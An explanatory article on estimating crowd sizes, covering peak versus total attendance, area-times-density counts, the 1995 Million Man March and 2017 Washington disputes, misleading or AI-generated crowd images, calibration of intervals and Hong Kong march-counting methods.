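# How AI systems should estimate and report disputed numbers when the evidence may be fabricated

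## What a crowd number claims and how it can be wrong

A crowd estimate is a figure for how many people were at an event where nobody sold tickets or counted heads at a gate. Police, organisers, journalists and statisticians have made these estimates for decades, often from photographs, and have often disagreed. People now also upload photographs of marches to AI systems, ask how many people were there, and get a number within seconds.

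On 16 May 2026, the day of the anti-immigration "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London, someone posted a picture of a vast crowd on X with two figures. The post attributed the first, 50,000, to the police and the second, 200,000 to 400,000, to the chatbot Grok as an estimate for that photograph alone. Malashenko (2026) reported in *Image Of Crowds Does NOT Show 'Unite The Kingdom' Rally In London* that the picture had been online since at least February. AI detection tools flagged it as edited or generated.

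Grok's range may or may not have been a fair count of the figures in the picture. Either way it gave no information about the rally. The user's short request contains three separate questions:

- Is the picture a true record of this event?
- How many people does it show?
- Which quantity does the user want: the number present at the busiest moment, the number who came at any time, or only the people in the frame?

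### Peak attendance, total attendance and the people in the frame

Peak attendance is the number of people present at the busiest moment, and total attendance is the number who came at any time. The two are equal at a concert where everyone arrives before the start and stays to the end, but total attendance can be much higher than the peak at a march or street festival, where people come and go.

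The statistician Schwarz, in *Estimating attendance at non-ticketed non-gated events*, measured the gap between peak and total attendance at the Powell Street Festival, a free event in a Vancouver park. On the first day of the 2014 festival, volunteers counted 2,442 people at 13:00, 3,252 at 15:00 and 2,448 at 17:00. The highest count is the best available figure for the peak. The sum of the three, 8,142, is not the total attendance, because it counts someone who stayed all afternoon three times and misses someone who left at 12:30. Other volunteers walked around the park and asked roughly every 50th person when their party had arrived and when it planned to leave. Schwarz corrected the answers for the fact that a wandering interviewer is more likely to meet people who stay a long time, and calculated that visitors were present for an average of just under 0.9 counts. Dividing 8,142 by that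 average gives his estimate of 9,093 visitors, nearly three times the highest head count.

A march's peak crowd can also be smaller than its total attendance. *Estimation of Static and Dynamic Urban Populations with Mobile Network Metadata* (2018) used phone-network data to estimate that a Liberation Day march through Milan peaked at 37,000 people. Official and unofficial figures for the total were 50,000 and 60,000. The researchers speculated that some marchers went home before others joined during the four hours. The gap grows over longer periods. For the 2013 Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage in India, *Social and Spatial Clustering of People at Humanity's Largest Gathering* (2016) gives 25 million people on the busiest day and 60.6 million over three months. A satellite image can't show whether the same pilgrims stayed for weeks or newcomers took their places.

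Two parties can therefore publish very different numbers because they measured different things. After a Stop the War march in London in February 2007, the police said 10,000 and the organisers 60,000. The BBC made a freedom of information request for the police's method, and *How many there?* (Rosenbaum, 2007) reported the reply. An officer on the steps of the National Gallery had looked over Trafalgar Square and judged that numbers "never exceeded 12,000 at any one time". The organisers' stewards had counted the people passing a fixed point for five minutes and scaled that up to the length of the whole march. The police had therefore estimated the peak crowd in one square, while the organisers had estimated the total along the route. Rosenbaum concluded that the police method was bound to underestimate the total number who took part. He could not say whether the organisers' number was sound,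 and people coming and going may explain only some of the sixfold difference.

The number of people in the frame is the smallest of the three quantities and the easiest to define. For CJR's *How many really marched in Hong Kong?* (2019), Steve Doig, a journalism professor who specialises in crowd counts, estimated that a press photograph of one packed street showed about 7,000 people. He added that this did not help with the day's total, because he had no idea how many other streets were full. *Crowd Counting with Decomposed Uncertainty* (2019) applies a neural network to very high-resolution images of the 2017 US presidential inauguration, and likewise states that the output is a count of only the people in the images.

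Trees, buildings and darkness hide some people even inside the frame. Watson and Yip (2011), in *How many were there when it mattered?*, compare them to people who do not answer a survey, because they belong to the population but are missing from the data, which makes the estimate less certain. Like Doig, an AI system with one photograph can estimate the number of people in the frame, but to estimate the whole march it also needs the route, the duration and how quickly people came and went.

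### Point estimates, intervals and calibration

A point estimate is a single number given as the best guess, such as 45,000 people. An interval is a lower and an upper figure, with a stated probability that the true value lies between them.

As a rough guide to the width, Watson and Yip put the standard error of a count from a reasonable photograph at about 10% of the count. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For 45,000 people, it would be about 4,500. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from about 38,000 to about 52,000.

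Coverage is the share of intervals, over many questions, that contain the true value. An estimator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose an AI system gives 90% intervals for ten crowds whose true sizes later become known. If it is calibrated, about nine of the ten intervals should contain the true size, so a single miss proves very little. Ten or eight would also be unremarkable, because a calibrated estimator gets eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. But it gets five or fewer less than twice in a thousand such sets, so if only five intervals contain the true size, the intervals are probably too narrow.

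An estimator can achieve good coverage by giving bounds too wide to be useful. One that always answered "between zero and ten million" would almost never be wrong. *Evaluating Crowd Density Estimators via Their Uncertainty Bounds* (2019) therefore proposes measuring both how often the true count for a patch of the image falls outside the crowd-counting software's stated bounds and how wide those bounds are.

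An interval also covers only the errors that its maker allowed for. In Schwarz's simulations, the intervals were as reliable as stated when all the assumptions held. But when visitors rounded their arrival and departure times to the nearest hour, and the head counts were also done on the hour, the estimates could be inaccurate. Schwarz's remedy was to count at ten past the hour. With photographs, the largest assumption is that the picture is what the user believes it is. If it isn't, a range of 38,000 to 52,000 may be accurate for the number of figures in the image but provide no evidence about how many people attended the event.

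### Four ways a picture can mislead

Some misleading pictures are genuine photographs of the right event, but selectively framed. The crowd scientist Keith Still, in remarks published by Manchester Metropolitan University (2017), noted that a person standing in front of a crowd sees "a sea of people" and may greatly overestimate its size. Milad Haghani, who studies crowd dynamics, told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that footage from further away makes a crowd look denser (*How accurate are crowd counts at large events?*). A tight crop can do the same, and a photograph from the hour before the speeches can make a large rally look thin. None of these pictures has been altered, so a forensic test for tampering won't detect a problem. They can be checked against another view, preferably one taken from above at a known time.

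A miscaptioned image is presented as showing a time, place or event that it does not show. In June 2026 people shared a video of a chanting crowd beside a beach as a protest in Albania against a resort backed by Jared Kushner and Ivanka Trump. Full Fact's *Footage of Spanish football fans shared as Albanian protest* (2026) matched buildings in the clip to a spot in A Coruña, in northern Spain, where supporters of the local football club were celebrating promotion. Real protests against the resort had taken place in Albania, which made the caption plausible. Even an accurate count of the people in the video would have been a count of football supporters, not protesters. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of misinformation involving images and other media, points out that software that looks for traces of editing does not help with such cases, because often nobody has altered the picture.

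Partly edited pictures are harder to reason about, since some of the crowd is real. After a protest by the Cockroach Janta Party at Jantar Mantar in Delhi on 6 June 2026, a photograph of a packed gathering spread online. Alphonso (2026), in *Delhi CJP Protest*, traced it to an original from the newspaper *The Hindu* that showed significantly fewer people. Somebody had used AI to add people, and one seated person appeared in at least three places. An estimator who finds the original can count the people in it, but the altered version alone shows, at best, a mixture of real and invented people in unknown proportions.

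A wholly AI-generated picture of a crowd contains no real people to count. Also in June 2026, before a by-election, people shared an image that appeared to show thousands at a rally against the Reform party in Wigan, in the north of England. According to Full Fact's *Fake image of 'anti-Reform' rally in Wigan shared ahead of by-election*, the large square in the picture does not exist, and the file carried an invisible watermark from OpenAI's image tools. Real anti-Reform events in the town had reportedly drawn around 60 people.

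An AI system can also be too suspicious. If it dismissed every striking crowd picture, it would discard real evidence. The Quint's *Image of large crowd at CJP protest Jantar Mantar is real* reports that people were sharing a genuine photograph of the same Delhi protest and claiming it was an AI fake. Two software detectors put the likelihood that the image was AI-generated at 0% and 1%, and the fact-checkers also found it in a published news article that named the photographer.

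The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) coordinates a network of fact-checking organisations and reports monthly figures. Its *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that 210 of the 1,361 fact-checks published by members in the EU and Norway in June 2026, or 15%, concerned AI-generated or AI-manipulated content. An earlier report (EDMO, 2025) called 12% a record. That month's count was also 210, out of 1,722 articles, so the higher share in June reflects fewer fact-checks overall. Neither percentage is the probability that a given user's photograph is fake, because fact-checkers choose suspicious items to examine. Miscaptioning also remains common, and EDMO lists out-of-context footage of the Albanian protests among the particularly widespread false stories of June.

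### Why the parties want different numbers

Organisers gain from a large number because, according to Watson and Yip, a movement that looks big recruits more easily, draws out its inactive sympathisers, and is harder for the authorities to refuse. Opponents gain from a small number for the same reasons. The sociologist Biggs adds in *Size Matters* (2015) that police and reporters, the usual alternative sources, tend to be unsympathetic to protesters, and that newspapers can pick whichever figure suits their view of the cause. Governments also have a stake. In GBH's *Politics Aside, Counting Crowds Is Tricky* (2017), the computer scientist Mubarak Shah recalled mass protests in Barcelona for which the government claimed a smaller crowd than the opposition did. But a government gains from a large number when the event is its own, such as an inauguration.

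Police also count crowds for practical reasons. Lovreglio and Haghani (2025) explain in *How do scientists estimate crowd sizes at public events* that an underestimate can leave too few staff and exits and, in the worst case, lead to a crush, while an overestimate can lead to needless street closures or cancellations. Watson and Yip think estimates made for crowd management should be free of political bias, but concede that the public often does not see them that way.

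Crowd estimates can differ widely even when nobody is cheating. Estimates for the 2011 royal wedding in London ran from 500,000 to 1,000,000, though no political cause was involved. Lovreglio and Haghani list several honest sources of error. Observers struggle to tell two people per square metre from three or four, and tend to settle on a whole number. Choosing four over three raises the total by a third. Observers also look at the liveliest and most tightly packed part of the crowd. Two counts half an hour apart can differ greatly because people have come and gone. So an AI system should not treat a gap between two figures as proof of lying. It also should not default to the midpoint, which is right only if both sides are wrong by the same amount.

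### Why crowds make a good test case

The methods are simple enough for a reader to check. In August 2025 a pro-Palestinian march crossed the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Police estimated the crowd at 90,000 and organisers at up to 300,000. In The Guardian's *We know the Sydney Harbour Bridge protest against the killing in Gaza* (2025), the crowd-safety lecturer Aldo Raineri used drone footage to estimate the crowd by multiplying area by density. The crowd stretched about 2.5 kilometres and the bridge roadway is 30 metres wide, which gives 75,000 square metres. At three or four people per square metre, that makes 225,000 to 300,000 people. Raineri called the figures "really rough".

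Dividing the police figure by the same area gives 1.2 people per square metre. The dispute is therefore about how tightly people stood, and whether they filled a 30-metre width in the streets leading to the bridge as well as on it. More photographs could answer both questions, at least for the moment of the footage, which makes this dispute easier to check than most political disputes about numbers.

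Researchers in this field also publish error bars. Watson and Yip give their 10%, and Schwarz reports a standard error of 877 on his estimate of 9,093 festival visitors. Readers can compare an AI system's stated uncertainty with these margins, which careful people achieved using good evidence. If a chatbot gives a narrower range from one photograph of unknown origin, it has almost certainly left out a source of error.

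The third reason is that usually nobody counts the crowd as it arrives. Stadiums count people as they enter, but a street march has many points of entry and nobody counting at most of them, so a wrong number may never be corrected. That makes honest uncertainty valuable, but it also makes coverage hard to measure, because checking coverage requires the true count. Tests of counting software avoid this problem by using images in which the number of people is already known. These tests measure how well a system counts the people in an image, but not how well it would estimate attendance at a march.

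For many purposes the exact figure hardly matters. Biggs argues for judging crowd size on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, such as from thousands to tens of thousands. On that scale, the two sides' figures for Sydney were about half a step apart. In Wigan, where the picture showed thousands and the real events drew about 60, the error was a factor of thirty or more, which is at least about one and a half steps.

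## Counting a standing crowd from photographs (Washington, 1995 and 2017)

A photograph of a large standing crowd usually shows too many people to count one by one, so estimators multiply the occupied area by the average number of people per square metre (the area-times-density method). Two well-documented disputes about such counts involve the National Mall, a long lawn running west from the Capitol in Washington. In 1995, two groups used photographs from the same helicopter flights, and one group's estimate was twice the other's. In 2017, published totals for a presidential inauguration varied even more widely, but in two separate comparisons the estimated crowd at the next day's protest was about three times as large.

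### Jacobs's method and densities

Herbert Jacobs was a former Wisconsin newspaperman who lectured at the University of California, Berkeley. When students gathered in the university's Sproul Hall Plaza, police estimated the crowd at 7,000 to 10,000, and the newspapers printed the figure. According to Time magazine, Jacobs bought an enlarged aerial photograph, ruled it into one-inch squares and spent four hours counting heads with a magnifying glass, reaching a total of 2,804.

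He then looked for a quicker way. The plaza had a pattern of 22-foot squares, so at later rallies he counted the students in several squares and worked out the average space per student. It ranged from 4 square feet in a tight crowd to 9.5 in a loose one. Watson and Yip, who date the method to 1967, give the rule in the form that estimators still use: about 1 person per square metre in a loose crowd, 2 in a solid crowd and 4 in a very dense one. American estimators usually use square feet per person instead. A square metre is 10.76 square feet, so 1, 2 and 4 people per square metre correspond roughly to 10, 5 and 2.5 square feet per person.

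Jacobs also had a shortcut, which was to add the length and breadth of the crowd in feet, then multiply by seven for a loose crowd or ten for a dense one. Because it adds the two sides instead of multiplying them, it suits only crowds of about the size he studied. For a dense square crowd 80 feet on a side, it gives 1,600 people, or 4 square feet each, which matches his tightest measurement. For a square 800 feet on a side, the area is a hundred times larger but the estimate rises only tenfold, to 16,000 people. That leaves 40 square feet each, which is far too sparse for a dense crowd.

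Density is rarely the same throughout a crowd. The sociologist Clark McPhail, who studied gatherings on the Mall for decades, credited Jacobs in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inaugural squeeze on the Mall?* (2008) with finding that people at the front take up 2.5 square feet each and people at the back about 7.5. The US Park Police, who counted crowds on the Mall for the National Park Service, adopted an average of 5. McPhail told Craig Chamberlain of the University of Illinois that their method required three numbers: the available space, the share of it occupied, and the density of the occupied part. Salon (2003) reported that the formula divided the Mall into eight panels of known area, and that McPhail and a colleague used it on an anti-war rally. The rally was small enough for the two professors to walk through it many times instead of relying on aerial pictures.

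Estimating density zone by zone can greatly change the total. Suppose a crowd fills 5,000 square metres at 4 people per square metre, 10,000 at 2 and 10,000 at 1. The total is 20,000 + 20,000 + 10,000 = 50,000. An observer on the stage who assumed the whole crowd was as dense as the front would get 100,000. McPhail thought organisers, journalists and inexperienced police officers often make this mistake, because from near ground level the whole gathering looks as tightly packed as its front rows.

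### Two counts of the Million Man March

The Nation of Islam, a Black religious and political organisation led by Louis Farrakhan, held the Million Man March on the Mall on Monday 16 October 1995. It declared that a million people had come before the official programme began, Janofsky reported that week in *How Many Men Were There In The Million Man March?* The Park Service estimated the crowd at 400,000 that evening. Farrakhan accused the agency of racism and threatened to sue.

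Farouk El-Baz, a geologist who directed Boston University's Center for Remote Sensing, made the best-known rival estimate in a study that the television network ABC commissioned. His paper *Remote Sensing, Controversy and the Million Man March* describes the method in unusual detail. His team studied a videotape of the march and scans of ten colour photographs from the Park Police. They divided the Mall with a grid and gave each part a density, from six people per square metre down to one person per five square metres. El-Baz set the upper limit by drawing a square metre on the laboratory floor and seeing how many people could easily fit inside it. After a night's work, the team reached a total of 878,587. He put the error margin at 25%, for a range of 658,940 to 1,098,234, and announced the result on live television on 19 October.

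Five days later El-Baz met Park Service managers, Park Police staff and representatives of the Nation of Islam. There he learned that the Park Police had combined three sources:

- enlarged stills from a helicopter's videotape
- the number of buses in the parking lots set aside for out-of-town visitors
- the number of Metro passengers above the normal figure for a Monday

The crew had shot 35mm photographs on the same flights, but the police did not use them because the film took time to process.

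The pictures had two serious weaknesses. The helicopter could not fly directly over the crowd for safety reasons, so the cameras photographed the Mall at an angle, and the Smithsonian museums and rows of trees hid large areas. The crew also made no photographic run between 11:30 and 15:00, although the rules required one every hour and the organisers put the peak at around 13:00. At the end of the meeting the Park Service signed a statement that its figure "can no longer be considered final", and offered El-Baz the original negatives for a recount.

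The team handled geometry more carefully in the second count. They scanned twelve photographs at high resolution and matched about 40 fixed points on each, such as road junctions and corners of buildings, to a map made from vertical aerial photographs. This let them convert areas in a slanted picture into true areas on the ground. Where they could make out individuals, they tagged each head or the top of its shadow, and counted 3,644 people at the Washington Monument this way. In most other places the crowd was too dense for that, so they again assigned densities, from six people per square metre down to one per ten square metres, first pixel by pixel and then in cells of a 50-metre grid. The two procedures gave similar totals. On 27 October El-Baz announced 837,214, with a margin of 20%, or roughly 670,000 to 1,005,000.

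### Why one count was twice the other

The gap in the flights cannot explain why the two estimates differ, because El-Baz used pictures from the same flights. If the crowd did peak at about 13:00, both counts missed the peak and may underestimate it.

Image quality is another possible cause. The Christian Science Monitor's *Glenn Beck rally attendance*, an article on a later dispute, attributes the difference to the Park Service's use of video stills and the university's use of negatives. But switching from the first scans to the original negatives lowered El-Baz's estimate by less than 5%. Video stills are worse than either, and the police may have missed some occupied ground in them. Even so, sharper pictures alone seem unlikely to double a total.

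The assumed density is a better explanation. El-Baz assumed six people per square metre in the densest areas, or about 1.8 square feet per person. According to him, the Park Police allowed 3 to 5 square feet, or 2.2 to 3.6 people per square metre. In those areas, he counted 1.7 to 2.8 times as many people as the police would have on the same ground. His total was 2.1 times theirs, so the choice of density could account for the entire gap if most of the crowd stood in those areas. He gave no breakdown by zone, so the exact share of the gap it explains is unknown.

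McPhail's measurements of the Mall illustrate the effect. For the Inquirer, he put the stretch from Third Street to 14th Street at 4,261 feet by 615 feet, or about 243,000 square metres. The table shows how many people that rectangle would hold if they covered all of it at a uniform density.

| Space per person | People per square metre | Where the figure comes from | People in the rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
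| 10 sq ft | 1.1 | Jacobs's loose crowd | 262,000 |
| 5 sq ft | 2.2 | Park Police average | 524,000 |
| 3 sq ft | 3.6 | Tightest Park Police figure | 874,000 |
| 2.5 sq ft | 4.3 | McPhail's upper limit | 1,048,000 |
| 1.8 sq ft | 6.0 | El-Baz's densest areas | 1,461,000 |

Photographs from the day of the march show the crowd filling two-thirds of the section between the Capitol and the Washington Monument, according to Stewart and Ruane (2008), in *Can Mall Be Filled For an Inauguration?*. Two-thirds of McPhail's rectangle is 162,000 square metres. A crowd of 400,000 in that space would average 2.5 people per square metre, which is within the police range. With 837,000 people the average would be 5.2, so almost all of the space would have to be close to El-Baz's maximum density. The comparison is somewhat unfair to El-Baz because he also counted people outside the rectangle, including a packed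 area near the Capitol.

Six people per square metre is also well above what other specialists use. The journalism professor Steve Doig allows 3 to 4 square feet per person for what he calls a "scary mosh pit crowd" (Nuckols, 2017, *When it comes to inaugural crowds, does size matter?*). A National Park Service planning document assumes 3 square feet per person in a square beside the Capitol, but only for short periods, and the march lasted all day. The laboratory floor test probably also overestimated the density, because people in a single marked square can lean over its edges into space that their neighbours would need in a continuous crowd. If they overhang by ten centimetres on every side, six people occupy 1.44 square metres, and the density is 4.2 people per square metre.

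Replacing six with four, and reducing the less crowded zones proportionally, would turn 837,214 into about 560,000. Roger Kennedy, the director of the Park Service, conceded a similar figure in the week of the march, telling Janofsky that the number was "north of 450,000, 500,000 or maybe 600,000". Watson and Yip write that the agency never retracted its estimate and that other statisticians have supported it. Today I Found Out's *How Do the Media and Police Estimate Crowd Sizes?* (2014), a popular article and so a weak source, reports that the researchers McPhail and John McCarthy examined the pictures in 2004 and judged 400,000 quite accurate.

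The combined evidence favours a figure of 400,000 to 600,000 for the times when the helicopter was flying. It does not show how many people were there at 13:00, or how many came over the whole day. A city official's estimate of "more than 1 million" was for the whole day, so it referred to a different quantity.

### What a margin of 20% meant

El-Baz wrote that the exact boundaries of the occupied areas and the variation in density determined his margin of error. The 20% figure was an expert's judgement. He did not show how he got it from these two factors, or state the probability that the true number lay within the margin. A reader could take the margin, for example, as a 95% interval, which would make the standard error about 10%, or as a standard error, which would make the 95% interval almost twice as wide, from about 510,000 to 1,165,000.

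Sampling would have given the margin a definite meaning. Watson and Yip recommend counting the people in a sample of grid squares, because the variation between squares gives a standard error for the estimate. Suppose an analyst picks 25 squares at random and finds an average of 2.4 people per square metre, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error of the average is 1.2 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.24, which is 10% of the average. El-Baz's team could not have done this across the whole Mall, because in most areas they could not tell people apart.

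Disagreement between analysts is another usable measure of uncertainty. After the broadcaster Glenn Beck's rally on the Mall in 2010, a firm working for CBS News had three people estimate the crowd from the same high-resolution aerial photographs. The Christian Science Monitor reported their combined result as 78,000 to 96,000, or 87,000 plus or minus about 10%. Beck claimed between 300,000 and 650,000.

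But neither approach reveals an error that everyone shares. If all three analysts use the same wrong density for a packed crowd, their estimates will agree closely and all be wrong. El-Baz's 20% margin had this weakness too. Changing his maximum from six people to four would have lowered the total to 560,000, well below the bottom of his range, so the margin can't have accounted for serious doubt about that maximum.

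The figure 837,214 also looks far more exact than it was. Its last digits come from adding many approximate products of area and density. If El-Baz had used 5.9 people per square metre instead of 6, and scaled the other densities to match, the total would have fallen by about 14,000. The margin of error was 167,000 either way, so only the first digit carries much information. "About 800,000, give or take 200,000" would have conveyed nearly everything the count could support.

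### The standard error of area times density

The usual way to combine the two sources of error is a short calculation. Write the true crowd as *N* = *A* × *D*, where *A* is the area and *D* the density. Suppose the estimated area is off by a fraction *a*, and the estimated density by a fraction *d*. The estimated crowd is then

*A*(1 + *a*) × *D*(1 + *d*) = *N*(1 + *a* + *d* + *ad*).

When both errors are small, the product *ad* is tiny and drops out, so the relative error of the total is approximately *a* + *d*. If the two errors are independent, meaning that the size of one gives no information about the other, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The relative standard error (RSE), which is the standard error divided by the estimate, therefore follows the rule

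RSE(*N*) = √(RSE(*A*)² + RSE(*D*)²).

If a crowd covers 20,000 square metres at 2 people per square metre, the estimate is 40,000 people. If the relative standard error is 10% for the area and 15% for the density, the relative standard error for the total is √(0.10² + 0.15²) = √0.0325, or about 18%. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 35%, so the range to report is 26,000 to 54,000.

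The combined error depends on the squares of the errors in area and density, so the larger one matters more. Halving the area error, from 10% to 5%, lowers the combined error only from 18% to about 16%, while halving the density error lowers it to 12.5%. Area is also often easier to measure, since maps show the size of a public square, so an estimator with extra time should usually use it to improve the density estimate.

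The rule fails if the errors are not independent. An analyst who draws the edge of the crowd too generously includes thinly occupied ground. If she then measures the average density inside that edge, it will be lower, and the two errors will partly cancel. But if she overestimates both area and density because she expects a big crowd, the errors reinforce each other. In the worst case they add, so errors of 10% and 15% give a total error of 25%.

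The accuracy of a crowd estimate also depends on whether the errors in different zones are independent. Suppose an analyst divides the crowd into 100 equal zones and judges the density of each with an independent error of 50%. Most of the errors cancel, and the total has an error of 5%. But if every zone has the same 15% error because the density scale is wrong, the total is also off by 15%, however many zones there are. A fine grid like El-Baz's reduces independent errors but not an error shared by every zone.

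Watson and Yip calculate that two compatible estimates can differ by a factor of two only if the relative standard error is about 20%, which they place at the upper end for photographic counts. The 1995 figures differ by slightly more than a factor of two, so the difference in assumed density is a much more natural explanation than chance error. Watson and Yip also recommend publishing the area and density with any total. If both sides had done so in 1995, readers would have seen at once that the dispute was mainly about crowd density.

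### How official counting ended

The Park Service had counted large events on federal land in Washington for two decades, at the request of Congress. Kennedy told Janofsky that organisers routinely complained that the estimates were too low, and that the agency would consider stopping. Farrakhan never filed the lawsuit, but the dispute led the agency to stop counting. Major J.J. McLaughlin, who had coordinated the estimates, said in 1996 that "no one ever felt we gave a fair estimate", according to Nuckols.

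The House Appropriations Committee wrote in its report on the agency's 1997 budget that it had provided no money for counting crowds on federal property in Washington, and that organisers who wanted a figure should hire a private firm. People often describe this as a ban, though according to Nuckols, later budgets did not repeat the restriction and the Park Service kept to it by choice. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of Questionable Actions Allegedly Taken by NPS Officials* (2017) confirms that there was no written policy on crowd counts, only a practice dating from the Million Man March.

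The Washington Post published an estimate of 1.8 million for the crowd at Barack Obama's first inauguration in January 2009. The Park Service made no count of its own, but announced that it did not contest the figure and would use it in future, as National Parks Traveler's *Post-Inauguration Facts and Figures from the NPS* (2009) reported. A reader could easily have mistaken that for confirmation. Doig found only about 800,000 people on the Mall in aerial photographs, though he left out the parade route. He told Nuckols that people had gathered around the television screens and left large stretches of the Mall mostly empty, although the pictures seemed to show it full.

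### Ratios between two crowds in 2017

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2017, and the Women's March filled much of the same ground the next day. Trump said the inauguration crowd "looked like a million, a million and a half people", while some reports put the crowd as low as 250,000, according to Scientific American (2017). PolitiFact later reported estimates from 250,000 to 600,000.

Keith Still and Marcel Altenburg, crowd scientists at Manchester Metropolitan University, analysed crowd density in seven video feeds. *Making crowd estimates is a mix of science, statistics, computer analysis* (Krieger, 2017) reports that they estimated about 160,000 people were on the Mall in the hour before Trump was sworn in, and at least 470,000 were in the same area for the Women's March. The ratio is about 2.9. Doig separately compared photographs taken at a slant by eye, and also concluded that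 the march was about three times as large.

The 470,000 figure has some independent support. Digital Design & Imaging Service photographed the march almost vertically from a tethered balloon, taking 2,100 images in four hours. It estimated 440,000 people on the Mall and in the surrounding streets, according to NPR's *Politics Aside, Counting Crowds Is Tricky* (2017), and put its data online so that others could repeat the count. The company's president, Curt Westergard, was aiming only for the right order of magnitude. The 160,000 figure is less secure. In Manchester Metropolitan University's *How many people were at Trump’s inauguration?* (2017), Still said that Trump's crowd was a third of the size of Obama's, which he took as more than a million. A third of a million is 333,000, about twice the 160,000 figure. The two figures may refer to different areas or different moments. Still also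 cautioned that counts of Obama's crowd varied, so any total based on them varies too.

The ratio between two crowds is much less affected by this problem. If the analysts' density scale were 30% too high, the true figures would be about 123,000 and 362,000 instead of 160,000 and 470,000. Both totals would fall by nearly a quarter, but the ratio would still be 2.9, because both contain the same error and it cancels when one is divided by the other.

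Errors that the two estimates do not share remain in the ratio. If both totals have the same relative standard error *r*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the relative standard error of the ratio is approximately

*r* × √(2(1 − *ρ*)).

If *r* is 18% and the errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), the ratio has an error of about 25%, which is worse than either total. If *ρ* is 0.8, the error falls to about 11%. The ratio and the totals are equally accurate when *ρ* is 0.5. A ratio is therefore more accurate than the totals only if the totals share most of their error, as they tend to when the same people apply the same method to the same place.

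The site, the analysts and their technique were the same on both days in Washington, but some conditions differed. Krieger mentions rain and fog, and crowds that spilled into side streets and alleys during the march. The result compares only the crowds on the Mall and might not hold for the whole city. Doig's agreement makes the ratio more convincing because he used different pictures and a different procedure. We can be confident about which crowd was larger, even though nobody knows either total to within 10%.

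Ratios only help if the photographs are comparable. If one was taken an hour before one ceremony and the other at the height of the next, the ratio would reflect differences in both timing and attendance. The two photographs should also show the same area.

### Cropped photographs and partisan answers

The inauguration also produced a documented case of selective framing. On 21 January 2017 Trump telephoned Michael Reynolds, the acting director of the Park Service, and asked for pictures of the event. According to the inspector general's public report, one employee concentrated on the part of the Mall where most of the crowd was standing when choosing them, and said this was a matter of professional judgement. Another picked what she thought were the best angles. The inspector general found nothing improper in how the agency handled the request.

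In September 2018, The Guardian obtained records from the inspector general under the Freedom of Information Act. PetaPixel's *Trump Had Inauguration Crowd Photos Edited, Report Claims* (2018) reports that Trump was angry about viral pictures in which his crowd looked smaller than Obama's. According to The Hill's *Photographer cropped inauguration photos to make crowd look larger after Trump intervention*, Trump asked for pictures that "accurately represented the inauguration crowd size", and a government photographer cropped them "where the crowd ended". The public report had not mentioned any cropping.

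Cropping out only empty grass doesn't change a count of the people in the frame, but it can lead an estimator to overstate the area the crowd covered. Suppose, for simplicity, that the Mall's eight panels are equal in size and that people fill three of them. A tight crop shows only packed ground. An estimator who assumes that the rest of the Mall looked the same will multiply by eight panels instead of three and get a total about 2.7 times too high. To avoid this, the estimator has to find the edges of the frame on a map and look for another picture of the ground beyond them. Without one, the count covers only the people in the frame.

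Some people misreport even a clear comparison. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) describes a survey of 1,388 American adults, conducted on the Sunday and Monday after Trump's inauguration, that used one photograph from that event and one from Obama's inauguration. Half of the sample was asked which picture came from which event. In that half, 41% of Trump voters, 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of people who had not voted answered incorrectly. Ignorance could explain some of these errors, since many respondents may never have seen the pictures and would naturally guess in favour of their own side.

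The other half were asked only which picture showed more people, and the answer was obvious. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the emptier picture, from Trump's inauguration, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. Schaffner and Luks concluded that some Trump voters knew the right answer and gave the wrong one to show support, which political scientists call expressive responding. Carelessness would produce a few wrong answers in any group, but it does not explain why the error rate among Trump voters was at least five times that of the other groups. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same pattern but a smaller effect.

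An AI system that receives a photograph and a user's firm opinion about it should therefore give the opinion little weight. A user who insists that the emptier picture shows the larger crowd may be expressing loyalty, which doesn't change the number of people in the picture.

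## Counting a moving march and ruling out impossible totals (Hong Kong, 2003 to 2019)

The crowds on the National Mall mostly stood still, so a photograph taken at the right moment could show nearly everyone. A photograph of a long march can't, because some people go home before others arrive. Hong Kong has an unusually rich record of attempts to solve this problem. Large crowds used to march through the centre on 1 July, the anniversary of the city's 1997 transfer from British to Chinese rule. From 2003, university teams counted the marchers and published totals as alternatives to those from the police and the organisers, usually a coalition called the Civil Human Rights Front.

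### Why area times density fails for a march

Multiplying area by density gives the number of people on the route at one moment. Watson and Yip add that both are hard to measure for a march, which may have a well-formed head and a ragged, spread-out tail, then bunch up again for the speeches.

The 2004 march shows how far the number of people on the route at one time can fall short of the total. *The Hong Kong 7/1 March* (2005), a page of translated press reports with commentary, describes an analysis of aerial photographs that found 72,000 people on the road at the peak, around 16:30. The organisers claimed 530,000. One of the march's planners explained that the three-kilometre route held about 170,000 people and took 90 minutes to walk, and that the march lasted five and a half hours, long enough for three such groups.

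The planner reasonably allowed for the road emptying and refilling, but used inputs that were too high. The 170,000 was the road's full capacity, which required about 60 people in each row, and Yip's team saw only 20 to 30. The five and a half hours included the time the last marchers took to finish after everyone had set off. If 72,000 people were on the route and each took 90 minutes to walk it, about 800 people were joining per minute. Marchers passed a point near the start for 225 minutes, so the total would be 180,000. Even that is probably too high, since it assumes the march was always as busy as at its peak.

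### Counting at two points

A team on a footbridge can avoid measuring area by counting the people who walk underneath. Nobody can count continuously for hours, so the counters typically work for one minute in every five and multiply their total by five. If they see 200 people in each sampled minute of a two-hour march, they estimate 24,000. This method misses anyone who left before the bridge or joined after it.

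Watson and Yip's method uses two points, A near the start and B near the end. Counters estimate the numbers passing each one, N_A and N_B. Interviewers at B also ask a sample of marchers whether they joined before A. If q is the share who say yes, then 1 − q is the share of people at B whom the counters at A missed. The total is

N = N_A + N_B(1 − q).

Suppose 40,000 people pass point A, 45,000 pass point B, and 70% of those interviewed at B had passed A. The remaining 30% of the people at B, or 13,500, joined later, so the total is 53,500. The calculation must use the share of people at B who had passed A. The share of people at A who also passed B is 79% (31,500 of 40,000), and using it instead would lower the total to about 49,500.

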